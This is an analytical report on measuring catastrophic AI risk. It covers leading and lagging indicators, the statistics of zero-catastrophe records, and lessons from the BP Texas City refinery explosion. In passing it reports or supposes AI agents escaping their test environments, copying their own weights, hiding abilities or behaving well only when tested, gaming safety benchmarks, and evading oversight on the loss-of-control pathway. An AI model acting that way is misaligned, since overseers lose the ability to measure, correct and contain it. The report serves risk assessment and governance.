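# Leading and Lagging Indicators of Catastrophic AI Risk

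## What leading and lagging indicators measure

A lagging indicator is a measure that moves only after harm has occurred, such as a count of accidents or deaths. A leading indicator moves before the harm, early enough for someone to act. Managers of refineries, factories and other hazardous sites use both to judge how safe their operations are. Researchers and governments now apply the same idea to artificial intelligence, but the outcome that worries them most is a catastrophe, and AI has not caused one. They therefore look to other signals, including near misses, tests of what models can do, trends in how long AI systems can work without help, the behaviour of models under test, the state of the safeguards around them, and expert forecasts. Some of these may predict catastrophe, but others may only track how much AI the world builds and uses.

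### Lead and lag are relative

The usual definitions come from workplace safety. *Using Leading Indicators to Improve Safety and Health Outcomes* (2019), a guide from the US workplace-safety regulator OSHA, describes leading indicators as "proactive, preventive, and predictive measures" of how well safety activities work, and lagging indicators as measures of past events such as injuries, illnesses and deaths. Practitioners do not agree on these definitions. In OSHA's summary of a meeting on leading indicators, some commenters put every indicator on a spectrum from the beginning of a work process to its end, and others said that no clear, widely held definition of a leading indicator exists.

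*Thinking about process safety indicators*, by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (2009), found no consistent distinction between leading and lagging indicators in two influential documents on industrial hazards. One of them, a British regulator's guide, can classify the same event either way. If a safety alarm fails during a routine test, the failure is a leading indicator by the guide's formal definition, because staff found it in a routine check and not after an accident. But the guide also treats leading indicators as measures of inputs and lagging indicators as measures of outcomes. On that reading the failure is a lagging indicator, because it shows that the plant had already been running with a defective safeguard. Hopkins concluded that the label hardly matters as long as the measure shows how well the controls work.

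Whether an indicator of AI risk is leading or lagging also depends on the outcome in question. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* notes that in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with limited supervision) from several leading companies escaped the environments in which their developers were testing them. An escape is a lagging indicator for the engineer in charge of containment, which has already failed, but a leading indicator for someone worried about a permanent loss of human control.

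A serious incident under European rules can likewise be a near miss when measured against catastrophe. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It also requires developers who sign it to report, normally within five days, a serious security breach in which a model copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage. A breach that goes no further is therefore still a serious incident under the Code. In this report it is a near miss, which from here on means an event that went part of the way towards catastrophe and ended without serious harm.

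### Catastrophe, and three ways to reach one

Whether an indicator is leading depends on the outcome it is meant to precede, and definitions of catastrophe differ widely. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, defines it as harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts over repeated rounds, used a lower threshold, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single large hurricane can cause financial losses that large. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, but presumably fewer risks would exceed 10% under Chin's definition. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) counts only an irreversible loss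 of human control over AI as a catastrophe.

In this report, a catastrophe is an event that causes very large and widespread harm, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of human control over AI systems. A costly outage that kills few people does not count. A pathway is a sequence of steps by which an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe, and most of the research covers three pathways.

In biological misuse, a person or group that wants to cause mass harm but lacks the expertise gets it from a model, then makes and releases a pathogen. Chin treats the model's capability as the hazard, the release as the event and the mass casualties as the consequence. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It is hard to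 assess how far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still stop such people.

A cyberattack starts with a model that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. Attackers use it against systems that many people depend on, such as critical infrastructure, and the failures spread. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, so a high score on such a test is a less clear sign of danger than a high score on a test of weapons knowledge.

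Loss of control occurs when a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend, evades their oversight, and reaches a position from which people can no longer direct, change or shut it down. It can happen without a malicious person. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this. By September, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), a number of researchers and industry leaders thought the danger urgent enough to justify slowing AI development. No catastrophe had occurred between those dates. Cotra attributes the change in opinion to a run of incidents in which models misbehaved and an apparent acceleration of AI progress. These people were therefore already acting on leading indicators, whether or not anyone had shown that the indicators predict anything.

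### The parts of risk

Catastrophic risk depends on more than a model's dangerous capabilities. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act ties large-scale risk to a model's capabilities, reach, autonomy and access to tools, as well as how its developer releases it and how easily someone could remove its guardrails. The Code of Practice expands this into 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in some way) and 13 features of the model's configuration and surroundings. Five factors are enough to sort indicators: what a model can do, whether the model or a user would do it, who has access, whether the safeguards hold, and how exposed society is.

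For a single pathway over a fixed period, the parts multiply:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(C)\,P(W \mid C)\,P(A \mid C,W)\,P(F \mid C,W,A)\,P(E \mid C,W,A,F)$$

Here $C$ means that some model has the capability, $W$ that a user or the model itself would attempt the harm, and $A$ that whoever would attempt it has the necessary access (for a model acting alone, access to tools and systems). $F$ means that the safeguards fail, and $E$ that society is too exposed to stop the damage from spreading. In an invented example, the capability certainly exists, and the chance of an attempt in a given year is 0.5, of access 0.2, of safeguards failing 0.1 and of society failing to contain the damage 0.1. The chance of catastrophe that year is then 0.001. If someone publishes a reliable way past the model's refusals and the chance of safeguard failure rises to 0.4, the chance of catastrophe rises to 0.004,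 but the results of capability tests stay the same.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers track two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators are measurable proxies for a risk. They are most often capability scores, but they can also come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminal use of language models. Key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. According to the framework, capability tests can no longer show that a model poses no risk once its dangerous capabilities pass a certain level.

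The table places the main proposed indicators on the part of risk that each bears on most directly.

| Indicator | What it measures | Part of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Whether a model can perform tasks that would help cause severe harm | Capability |
| Uplift trial | The extra ability a person gains from a model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have | Capability |
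| Time horizon | The length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete at a given success rate, usually 50% | Capability |
| Automation of AI research | How much of the work of building AI the AI systems do themselves | Capability, mostly future |
| Propensity test | How often a model behaves in a harmful or unauthorised way when it could do so | Willingness of the model |
| Criminal use of models | How often, and how ably, people try to do harm with AI | Willingness of users |
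| Release strategy, number of users, tool permissions | Who can reach the capability, and what the model can reach | Access |
| Safeguard tests | How often attackers or models get past the technical and organisational measures meant to stop harm | Safeguards |
| Near misses | Events in which something failed and something else held, or luck did | Safeguards |
| Speed of repair in critical systems | How long known weaknesses stay open | Exposure of society |

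The table has no row for counts of deaths and losses, because they record what happens after all five parts have gone wrong. It has no row for expert forecasts either, because a forecaster has to weigh all five parts at once. Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a different kind of indicator. It can make measurements of capability and propensity less trustworthy, because a model that recognizes a test may hide an ability or behave well only while observed.

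Assigning each indicator to one part is a simplification, because the parts are not independent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a more capable model is both more likely to pursue unintended goals and better able to escape control. If that is right, a rise in $C$ also raises $W$ and $F$, which is a fair reason to keep watching capability on the loss-of-control pathway. This reason is weaker on the biological pathway, where the willingness is a person's. A more capable model does not in itself make that person more willing, though it may tempt more people by making success look more likely.

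### Activity is easy to mistake for risk

An activity measure records how much of something people do, and it can rise while risk stays flat or falls. In an example from OSHA's guide, trips and falls on a car assembly line hurt 22 workers in a year, so managers start counting daily floor clean-ups. In one scenario, the staff complete every clean-up but people keep falling, because the staff clean in the afternoon and the floor is cluttered again by morning. Hopkins similarly notes that a plant can carry out all its equipment safety tests on schedule and find that many of the items fail.

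An AI developer's count of safety evaluations measures how much testing was done, not how the models behaved in the tests. The test results are more useful.

Growth in AI use can make AI seem to be getting more dangerous when it isn't. The share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. If each of those firms had the same small chance of an AI accident in both years, the number of accidents would have more than doubled, even though AI was no more dangerous to each firm that used it. Lists of proposed warning signs often mix measures of danger with measures that can rise when danger doesn't. SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, from a Singapore conference on AI, calls for setting thresholds in advance for cyberattacks and demonstrations of dangerous abilities, but also for computing power and lawsuits, which may be about copyright.

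Activity is still relevant to risk. More users mean more chances that one of them is malicious, which is why the Code of Practice lists the number of users among its sources of risk. But the Code also notes that a small number of actors can trigger disproportionate harm, and the total number of users is little help in judging whether those few have what they need for a biological attack.

### Five questions for any indicator

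An indicator of "AI risk" in general usually bears on only one pathway to catastrophe, or on none in particular. For example, a test of laboratory knowledge may be informative about biological misuse but useless for predicting whether a model would resist shutdown.

An indicator's lead time is the interval between its signal and the harm. Developers often defend a model with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. Many safety cases depend on the assumption that evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous capability arrives, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. When that happens, the warning may come too late to use.

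An indicator can rise without risk rising. This is clearest for activity measures, but it can also happen with capability scores. In 2024 most evaluations covered tasks much easier than anything a catastrophe would require (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Low scores were reassuring, since a model that fails an easy task will probably fail a harder one, but high scores were much weaker evidence that a model was dangerous. The Carnegie Endowment proposed "limit evals", which are about as hard as the feared act. One example is testing whether a model can walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. Such tests are slow and expensive, but their scores are more closely tied to the danger.

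An indicator's predictive validity is how well its value forecasts the outcome it stands for. Nobody can measure this directly for AI catastrophes because none have happened, and even a long record without one puts only a loose limit on how high the risk could be. Researchers can check indicators against less severe outcomes, such as real incidents, but much of that work remains undone. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) lists the question of which indicators would show that a minor deviation is a warning shot for something worse as an open research problem.

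Indicators differ in how easily they can be gamed. Hopkins observed that once rewards or penalties depend on an indicator, people have a reason to manage the indicator instead of the hazard. Measures of activity are the easiest to game. A manager can shorten a training course to put more people through it without feeling dishonest, whereas hiding equipment failures requires deceit. With AI, the system being tested may also game the indicator. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour.

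### Why the choice matters to governments

AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess, so governments have to make decisions before the evidence is complete. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society unprotected. Waiting is more dangerous for catastrophic risks than for most policy problems, because conclusive data might not exist until a catastrophe happens.

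Governments agreed in Paris in 2015 to hold warming well below 2°C, and periodic scientific reviews can report how far the world is from that limit. The *International AI Safety Report* is also a periodic review for governments, but it has no agreed quantity to report against. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, India's technology minister noted "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) found that the instruments of international AI governance remain fragmented despite shared concerns, and participants at the Singapore conference expected difficulty even in agreeing on what a catastrophe is. A single number might not help much anyway, because average temperature summarises the state of one physical system, while the five parts of AI risk can move in opposite directions in the same month.

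Experts disagree about how tightly to tie policy to the available indicators. The Singapore conference called for thresholds and responses to be set in advance, so that governments do not get used to each small worsening and act too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises against using indicators as trip wires that automatically trigger a response, and argues that they are useful for regular assessment and for providing a shared vocabulary. The case for committing in advance is strongest for indicators that have a record of accurate prediction, but there has been little opportunity to test most of them. Catherine Régis, Lee Tiedrich and Sarah Bérubé, writing for the OECD's AI policy site, would put less weight on prediction and more on resilience, meaning fewer vulnerabilities and less room for harm to spread. Under that approach, governments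 would still need measurements to find out where they are exposed.

A good indicator can also fail because people don't believe it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two competing laboratories, each with a private warning system, deciding whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Each has reason to suspect that the other is exaggerating the danger to slow it down, so even a compelling warning may not lead them to act together. If the model is right, an indicator that outsiders can check is more useful to a government than a more sensitive one that only the developer can see.

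## What a record without a catastrophe can and cannot show

No AI catastrophe has happened, including in the roughly four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This is the simplest reason to doubt a warning about AI. People who expect little danger can fairly cite it as evidence, but it is weaker evidence than it seems.

### The rule of three

Suppose that catastrophes strike at random, at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of seeing none in $T$ years is then $e^{-\lambda T}$. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have made the quiet record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left is the 95% upper bound:

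$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

With $T = 4$, the bound is about 0.75 catastrophes a year, so four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above that. Ruling out a rate of 1% a year would take 300 years without one.

Doctors call this the rule of three. If a complication has not occurred in $n$ patients, its true risk could still be as high as $3/n$, the upper bound at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from a new kind of operation. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson give the example of a hospital that put 100 low-risk heart patients in ordinary beds without monitors and saw no harm. The risk could still be 3%, but that is a worst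 case. For a best guess they propose $2/(5n)$, which is 0.4% here. They also warn that combining worst cases compounds the pessimism. Multiplying upper bounds for each of the five parts of AI risk would give a figure much more pessimistic than the 95% label suggests.

The rule assumes a constant rate, but the rate for AI isn't constant because developers replace their models every few months. If the rate had doubled every year, the same four years without an event would be compatible with a rate of 3.2 events a year in the fifth year, more than four times the bound for a constant rate. If each new model were so different that the count had to start again, three months without an event would rule out only rates above 12 a year.

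Part of the old record presumably applies to new models, since they resemble old ones, but nobody knows how much. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that a failure record predicts the future only if later failures arise in the same way as earlier ones, and that there is no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Even a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the one it removes. Driverless cars have the same problem. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), changes to a car's machine-learning core change the set of failures that its safety system has to catch.

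*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a driverless car's record in an old setting should add to confidence in its safety in a new one. In its example, assessors start 80% confident that the car is safe enough, and the car then completes 200 test scenarios in the new setting without failure. With no earlier record, their confidence should be at least 84.4%. A thousand failure-free scenarios from the old setting raise that minimum only to about 89.9%, where it levels off. A longer record from the old setting can't raise this limit, which depends on what the assessors assumed beforehand.

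A long record without a catastrophe can even reduce confidence in a system's safety. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the usual assumption that tests are independent. As the system passes more tests, a conservative estimate of confidence then rises for a while, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero. If the tests are similar, a system that passes the first will probably pass the rest, even if it has faults. Similarity between tests eventually explains a very long run of passes better than a low but nonzero failure rate does. Years of AI use without a catastrophe may also be similar to one another. If the only thing missing in each year was a competent attacker, all those years together provide little more evidence than a single trial.

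### How far quiet years should move an opinion

An upper bound leaves out what people believed beforehand. Bayesian statistics puts it back, by asking how much better one hypothesis predicted the record than another did. Take someone who thinks the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 1% and someone who thinks it is 10%. Four quiet years favour the first opinion by

$$\left(\frac{0.99}{0.90}\right)^4 \approx 1.46$$

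to 1. An onlooker who began undecided between the two should now put 59% on the lower risk, and the onlooker's estimate of next year's risk should fall only from 5.5% to about 4.7%. It would take about 31 quiet years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. More extreme opinions suffer sooner: against someone who thought the annual risk was 50%, the same four years favour the 1% estimate by about 15 to 1.

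Assuming complete ignorance does not avoid the argument about prior beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer with one kind of ignorance, who has seen a system run for some time without failure, should give it even odds of lasting as long again. Applied to AI, that means a 20% chance of catastrophe in the fifth year. Another formula in their paper, for a different kind of ignorance, gives 17%, and the best-guess formula of Quigley and colleagues gives 10%. All three use the same data, so the differences come entirely from the assumptions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) makes this objection in general terms and advises analysts to use everything they know, since it is "better to be candid than conservative". For AI, the years without a catastrophe can't settle the argument, so it has to be about capabilities, safeguards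 and the other parts of risk.

### Where counting eventually works

Counting does work for some rare harms. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Showing that their rate is 20% lower, if it really is, would take about 11 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

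Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that self-driving cars were safe through test driving before sale. But a larger fleet would gather the evidence faster, and ten thousand cars would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks. Road deaths are also frequent enough to provide a benchmark for comparison. For a catastrophe that would affect the whole world, we can't enlarge the sample or use such a benchmark, because there is only one world to observe and each year adds only one year of evidence.

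Even for cars, mileage is only part of the evidence of safety. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to an engineers' mailing list, a safety researcher who had revisited the RAND calculation argued that nobody builds a car without reasons to think it is safe, and that confidence after a safe record still depends heavily on how good those reasons were.

### When rare events carry most of the harm

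The size of catastrophes causes a separate problem from their frequency. Measuring 20 adults gives a fair idea of average height because heights cluster around the average. Losses from some hazards are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but still account for much of the total.

The Pareto distribution is a standard model of this. The chance that a loss exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x_m}{x}\right)^{\alpha}, \quad x \ge x_m$$

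where $x_m$ is the smallest loss that counts and $\alpha$ sets how fast large losses become rare. The average loss is $\alpha x_m/(\alpha - 1)$ when $\alpha$ is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With $\alpha = 1.1$, the average is 11 times $x_m$, but half of all losses are below 1.9 times $x_m$. The worst 1% of events account for about 66% of the expected harm.

Suppose someone has a record of 20 such losses. There is an 82% chance that it contains none of the worst 1%, and in that case its average will typically be about a third of the true average, even if the data are accurate. The minority of short records that do include a loss from the worst 1% give an average that is far too high.

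Nobody knows $\alpha$ for AI, or whether harm from AI follows this distribution at all, but a cruder example doesn't depend on either. If AI accidents kill 100 people in an ordinary year, and there is also a 1% annual chance of an event that kills 10 million, the expected toll is about 100,100 deaths a year, but four years of records will most likely show only 100 a year.

### From small events to large ones

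When large events are too rare to count, researchers can infer their frequency from small ones if the same process produces both and the relation between size and frequency is stable. Impact craters come close to meeting these conditions. Small and large asteroids hit the Earth in the same way, and astronomers can compare the pattern of crater sizes with that on other bodies in the solar system or count the asteroids directly. But Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) point out in *Anthropic Shadow* that the pattern is an average over long periods and may mislead if the number of asteroids changes.

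Engineers extrapolate in a similar way when they test a bridge under heavier loads than traffic will ever put on it. This works because steel behaves continuously, so a little more load causes a little more strain. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of inputs that nobody thought of, so it may handle a million ordinary cases and then fail on the next one.

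Extrapolation also fails when large events come from a different process than small ones. Chatbots that give bad medical advice may harm many people, but counting those cases reveals little about the chance that someone will use a model to make a pathogen. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how several models that are each below the danger threshold could exceed it when someone combines them. Records of models acting alone would not reveal that risk. A well-known extrapolation in industrial safety assumes a fixed ratio of minor accidents to fatal ones, and it is also suspect until someone shows that the two kinds of accident have the same causes.

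### Whether survival hides the danger

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that the historical record is biased as well as short. An event that killed everyone would leave nobody to observe it, so survivors should expect to see fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would produce.

Their model has one possible disaster, such as the eruption of a supervolcano. It occurs in a given period with probability $P$, and humanity survives it with probability $Q$. Among the histories that still contain people, the disaster appears with probability

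$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}$$

If the probability of an eruption is $P = 0.5$ and the probability that humanity survives one is $Q = 0.1$, half of all histories include an eruption, but only 1/11 of the histories with survivors do. The record therefore understates the danger by a factor of 5.5, and this factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. "Anthropic Shadow" concludes that past frequencies deserve no confidence for events that would certainly end humanity.

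Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. If the true eruption rate were 1/2, survivors would see a rate of about 1/11 in their record. But humanity would survive each period with a probability of only 55%, compared with 92% if the true rate were 1/11. That difference compounds over a long history, so our survival strongly favours the lower rate. Thomas argues that this evidence exactly cancels the bias in the record, which makes the observed frequency a fair guide to the true rate.

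He compares the survivor to a man who flips a coin to find out whether it is biased. The man's dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads, but this time it stays quiet. Once the man has counted the heads, he learns nothing more about the coin from the dog's silence. Similarly, once geologists have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions occur from the fact that none was fatal.

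*Against Anthropic Shadow*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches the same conclusion with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000 games. Surviving the first round is therefore evidence that the player picked the safer gun. One commenter objected that survivors can only observe their own survival and should calculate accordingly, but later withdrew the argument.

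The objections also depend on an assumption about how people should reason about chance before they know who or where they are. Thomas expects this question to be controversial, and some answers to it would undermine his result. The forum essay finds that the bias returns if there are a great many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their planet's history. That comparison is a rather special choice, and the case against the bias seems stronger to me.

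The dispute makes little difference for AI. It doesn't arise for a catastrophe that kills a million people, because nearly everyone would survive to record it. For an event that would kill everyone, the four years without a catastrophe favour a 1% annual risk over a 10% one by 1.46 to 1 if Thomas is right, and favour neither if Ćirković and colleagues are right.

### Alarms about rare events

Since the record can't settle the matter, people look for leading indicators, but rarity makes even a good one hard to read. Imagine an indicator that gives an alarm in 90% of the years before a catastrophe and in only 10% of other years. If catastrophes follow 1% of years, 1,000 years would look like this:

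| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe follows | 9 | 1 |
| No catastrophe follows | 99 | 891 |

Of the 108 alarms, 9 are correct, or about 8%. The indicator is a good one, but quiet years outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so false alarms in 10% of the quiet years far outnumber correct alarms in 90% of the others. Even if the indicator never missed a catastrophe, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. To make half of them correct, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10% to about 0.9%.

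Acting on such an alarm can still be sensible, even though eleven out of twelve are false. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a $1 billion precaution would halve its probability. Without an indicator, the risk in a given year is 1%, so the precaution saves $0.5 billion on average and isn't worth buying. After an alarm, the risk is 8.3%, so the precaution saves about $4.2 billion on average and is worth buying. A $10 billion precaution with the same effect would not be.

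An easy first response to an alarm is to check another indicator. If a second indicator of the same quality also gives an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the probability rises from 8% to 45%. Independence is hard to achieve with AI indicators, though, because two tests of the same model can both go wrong if the model detects that it is being tested. False alarms also do harm that this calculation leaves out, since people who have experienced several may ignore the next alarm.

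### Testing an indicator without a catastrophe

The 90% and 10% in that example are invented, and nobody can measure a real detection rate without catastrophes. Estimating a 90% rate to within 10 percentage points would take about 35 catastrophes, or 3,500 years at one per century.

Kasirzadeh describes the same difficulty in the safety policies of AI companies. Anthropic's first policy, for example, used test results and other observations to sort models into safety levels, as a proxy for catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe. Researchers can check whether such a classification is reliable by having different evaluators repeat it. Checking whether it is valid, meaning that the levels reflect the real risk, is harder because evaluators could all agree on a wrong classification.

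The practical substitute is an intermediate outcome, meaning an event on the pathway to catastrophe that happens often enough to count. Road safety again provides the clearest example. When the RAND report appeared, the safety engineer Peter Bishop suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop (2016) noted in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that seat belts and air bags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and that they will still be there when the driver is a computer. By RAND's figures, it would take 1.6 million failure-free miles to show that driverless cars match the human rate of reported crashes, compared with 275 million for deaths. The substitution works because changing the driver leaves the step from crash to death mostly unchanged. Crashes would be a much worse guide to deaths if a manufacturer also removed the seat belts.

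*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives a formal method for using such outcomes. Engineers start with an estimate of how reliably each safety barrier works, update it as they see the barrier succeed or fail in operation, and use the result to recalculate the risk of an accident. The same can be done for the safeguards around an AI model before any catastrophe occurs. Suppose a developer expects the safeguards to fail 10% of the time and gives this estimate the weight of ten trials. Attackers then get past them in 30 of 100 realistic attempts. The estimated failure rate rises to 31 out of 110, or 28%. If the other four parts of the risk keep their values from the earlier invented example, the estimated annual chance of catastrophe rises from 0.1% to 0.28%.

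The calculation is only as good as its model of how the parts fit together. Littlewood and Strigini warned against assuming that separate protections fail independently. In experiments, versions of the same program written by different teams tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. Layers of AI safeguards may also fail together, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat one is more likely to defeat the next. In addition, an indicator that forecasts safeguard failures has been tested only on those failures, and the steps from there to mass harm are still supported only by argument.

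## How other hazardous fields have tested their warning indicators

Some industries with rare disasters have kept records for decades, long enough to check whether the signs their managers watched were closely related to later disasters. Oil refining shows how a popular indicator can mislead. Nuclear regulators have a method for scoring near misses, and economists have tested a warning indicator against dozens of banking crises.

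### A refinery with a good injury record

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never went off. The liquid then shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

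The CSB, the federal board that investigates chemical accidents, found in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) that the refinery's injury rate before the explosion was a third of the industry average. In July 2004 the site's managers told a visiting executive that the rate was their best ever. The standard US injury rate leaves out deaths, and three workers died at the refinery that year. A BP vice president responsible for refinery safety said executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but held back because injury rates had improved.

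Measures of process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and chemical releases, worsened over the same period. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The refinery aimed to complete 90% of its process-safety repairs and other corrective actions on time, but the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. The manager in charge noted that the figure had fallen since BP took it out of the bonus formula. The injury rate stayed in the formula as its only safety measure.

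There were also near misses in the unit that exploded. The same stack had released flammable material eight times in earlier years, and the company investigated only two of these as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. A programme to improve workers' behaviour logged 48,000 safety observations in 2004, but observers seldom looked at process safety.

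Some people at the refinery did see the danger. In a survey of 1,080 employees a few months before the explosion, consultants found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Eight days before the explosion, the site's own safety plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. BP had these warnings, but its executives gave more weight to the one reassuring number.

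BP appointed an independent panel, led by former US secretary of state James Baker, to examine its safety culture. The panel concluded that BP had "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign of acceptable process safety (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*). It also warned that people may become complacent after a period without accidents, because they forget how their safety systems were meant to work (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

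OSHA, the workplace-safety regulator, made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates. After an explosion killed 23 people at another Texas plant in 1989, the agency promised to take the risk of catastrophe into account. But the CSB found that between 1995 and the Texas City explosion, federal inspectors carried out no planned comprehensive process-safety inspections at oil refineries.

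Texas City is strong evidence against using injury rates to predict explosions, because the rate looked excellent when the danger was high. It is weaker evidence that leaks predict explosions. Baker's panel found significant process-safety problems at all five of BP's US refineries, and only one of them had a disaster on this scale. Investigators who work backwards from a disaster nearly always find warning signs. To learn how often such signs lead to disaster, they would also need to study the refineries where leaks increased and nothing exploded.

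Everyday chatbot errors are AI's equivalent of workplace slips and falls, and they are just as poor a guide to catastrophe. Some refinery explosions start with a leak, so engineers know to count leaks, but nobody has established which small events would lead to an AI catastrophe.

### Choosing events to count

Baker's panel partly blamed BP's reliance on lagging indicators. Hopkins thinks the injury rate misled BP because it measured the wrong hazard, and that it would have misled BP even if it were a leading indicator. An airline's staff injury rate is similarly a poor guide to how safe the airline is to fly with. The panel's most important proposal was itself a lagging indicator, a combined count of fires, explosions, leaks and injuries caused by the refining process.

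Hopkins sorts measures into three types: safety activities, such as the share of alarm tests done on schedule; failures that staff find during those tests; and failures in use, such as an alarm that fails to sound when needed. He prefers failures in use because each one brings the plant closer to an accident. If these are too rare to give a meaningful rate, managers should measure earlier events instead, going back only as far as they need to find events frequent enough to count.

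Whether an event happens often enough to track depends on how many sites are in the sample. A single refinery may go many years without a death, while the whole industry has enough deaths to calculate a rate. Similarly, attempts by AI models to copy themselves out of secure storage may be too rare at one company to show a trend, but regulators could perhaps find one by combining reports from all developers.

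Some warnings are too unusual to be counted. Part of a gas plant at Longford, Australia, became abnormally cold before the plant exploded in 1998, and the company did not treat this as a warning. Hopkins argues that companies should look for such events and act on them without trying to turn them into a statistic.

After Texas City, the CSB recommended that the industry agree on common indicators. In response, the American Petroleum Institute released a standard called API RP 754 in 2010 and last revised it in 2021, according to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The standard has four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators suitable for nationwide public reporting, while Tiers 3 and 4 are leading indicators for use inside each plant. The last column of the table suggests rough counterparts for AI.

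| Tier | What it covers in a refinery | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with greater consequences | A model escapes its test environment and does serious damage outside |
| 2 | Leaks with lesser consequences | A model escapes and does little or no damage |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a tower filled above its safe limit | A monitor blocks a model's attempt to escape |
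| 4 | How well staff maintain the safety systems, such as overdue inspections | Known security flaws that the developer has not fixed in time |

The tiers make it harder for a company to point to a good injury rate while its leaks increase. But common definitions are not evidence that the lower tiers predict the upper ones. The safety centre run by IChemE, a professional body for chemical engineers, cautions that lagging measures do not necessarily predict future accidents, and that leading measures are "also not predictive of the future". It recommends tracking them anyway, because they show a plant's current state and give managers something to act on.

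The public tiers are also the last to change. If AI developers copied this arrangement, outsiders would see escapes but not blocked attempts or unfixed flaws. That may be reasonable where regulators can inspect the plant, but it would be less useful to a government that wants early warning of a catastrophe.
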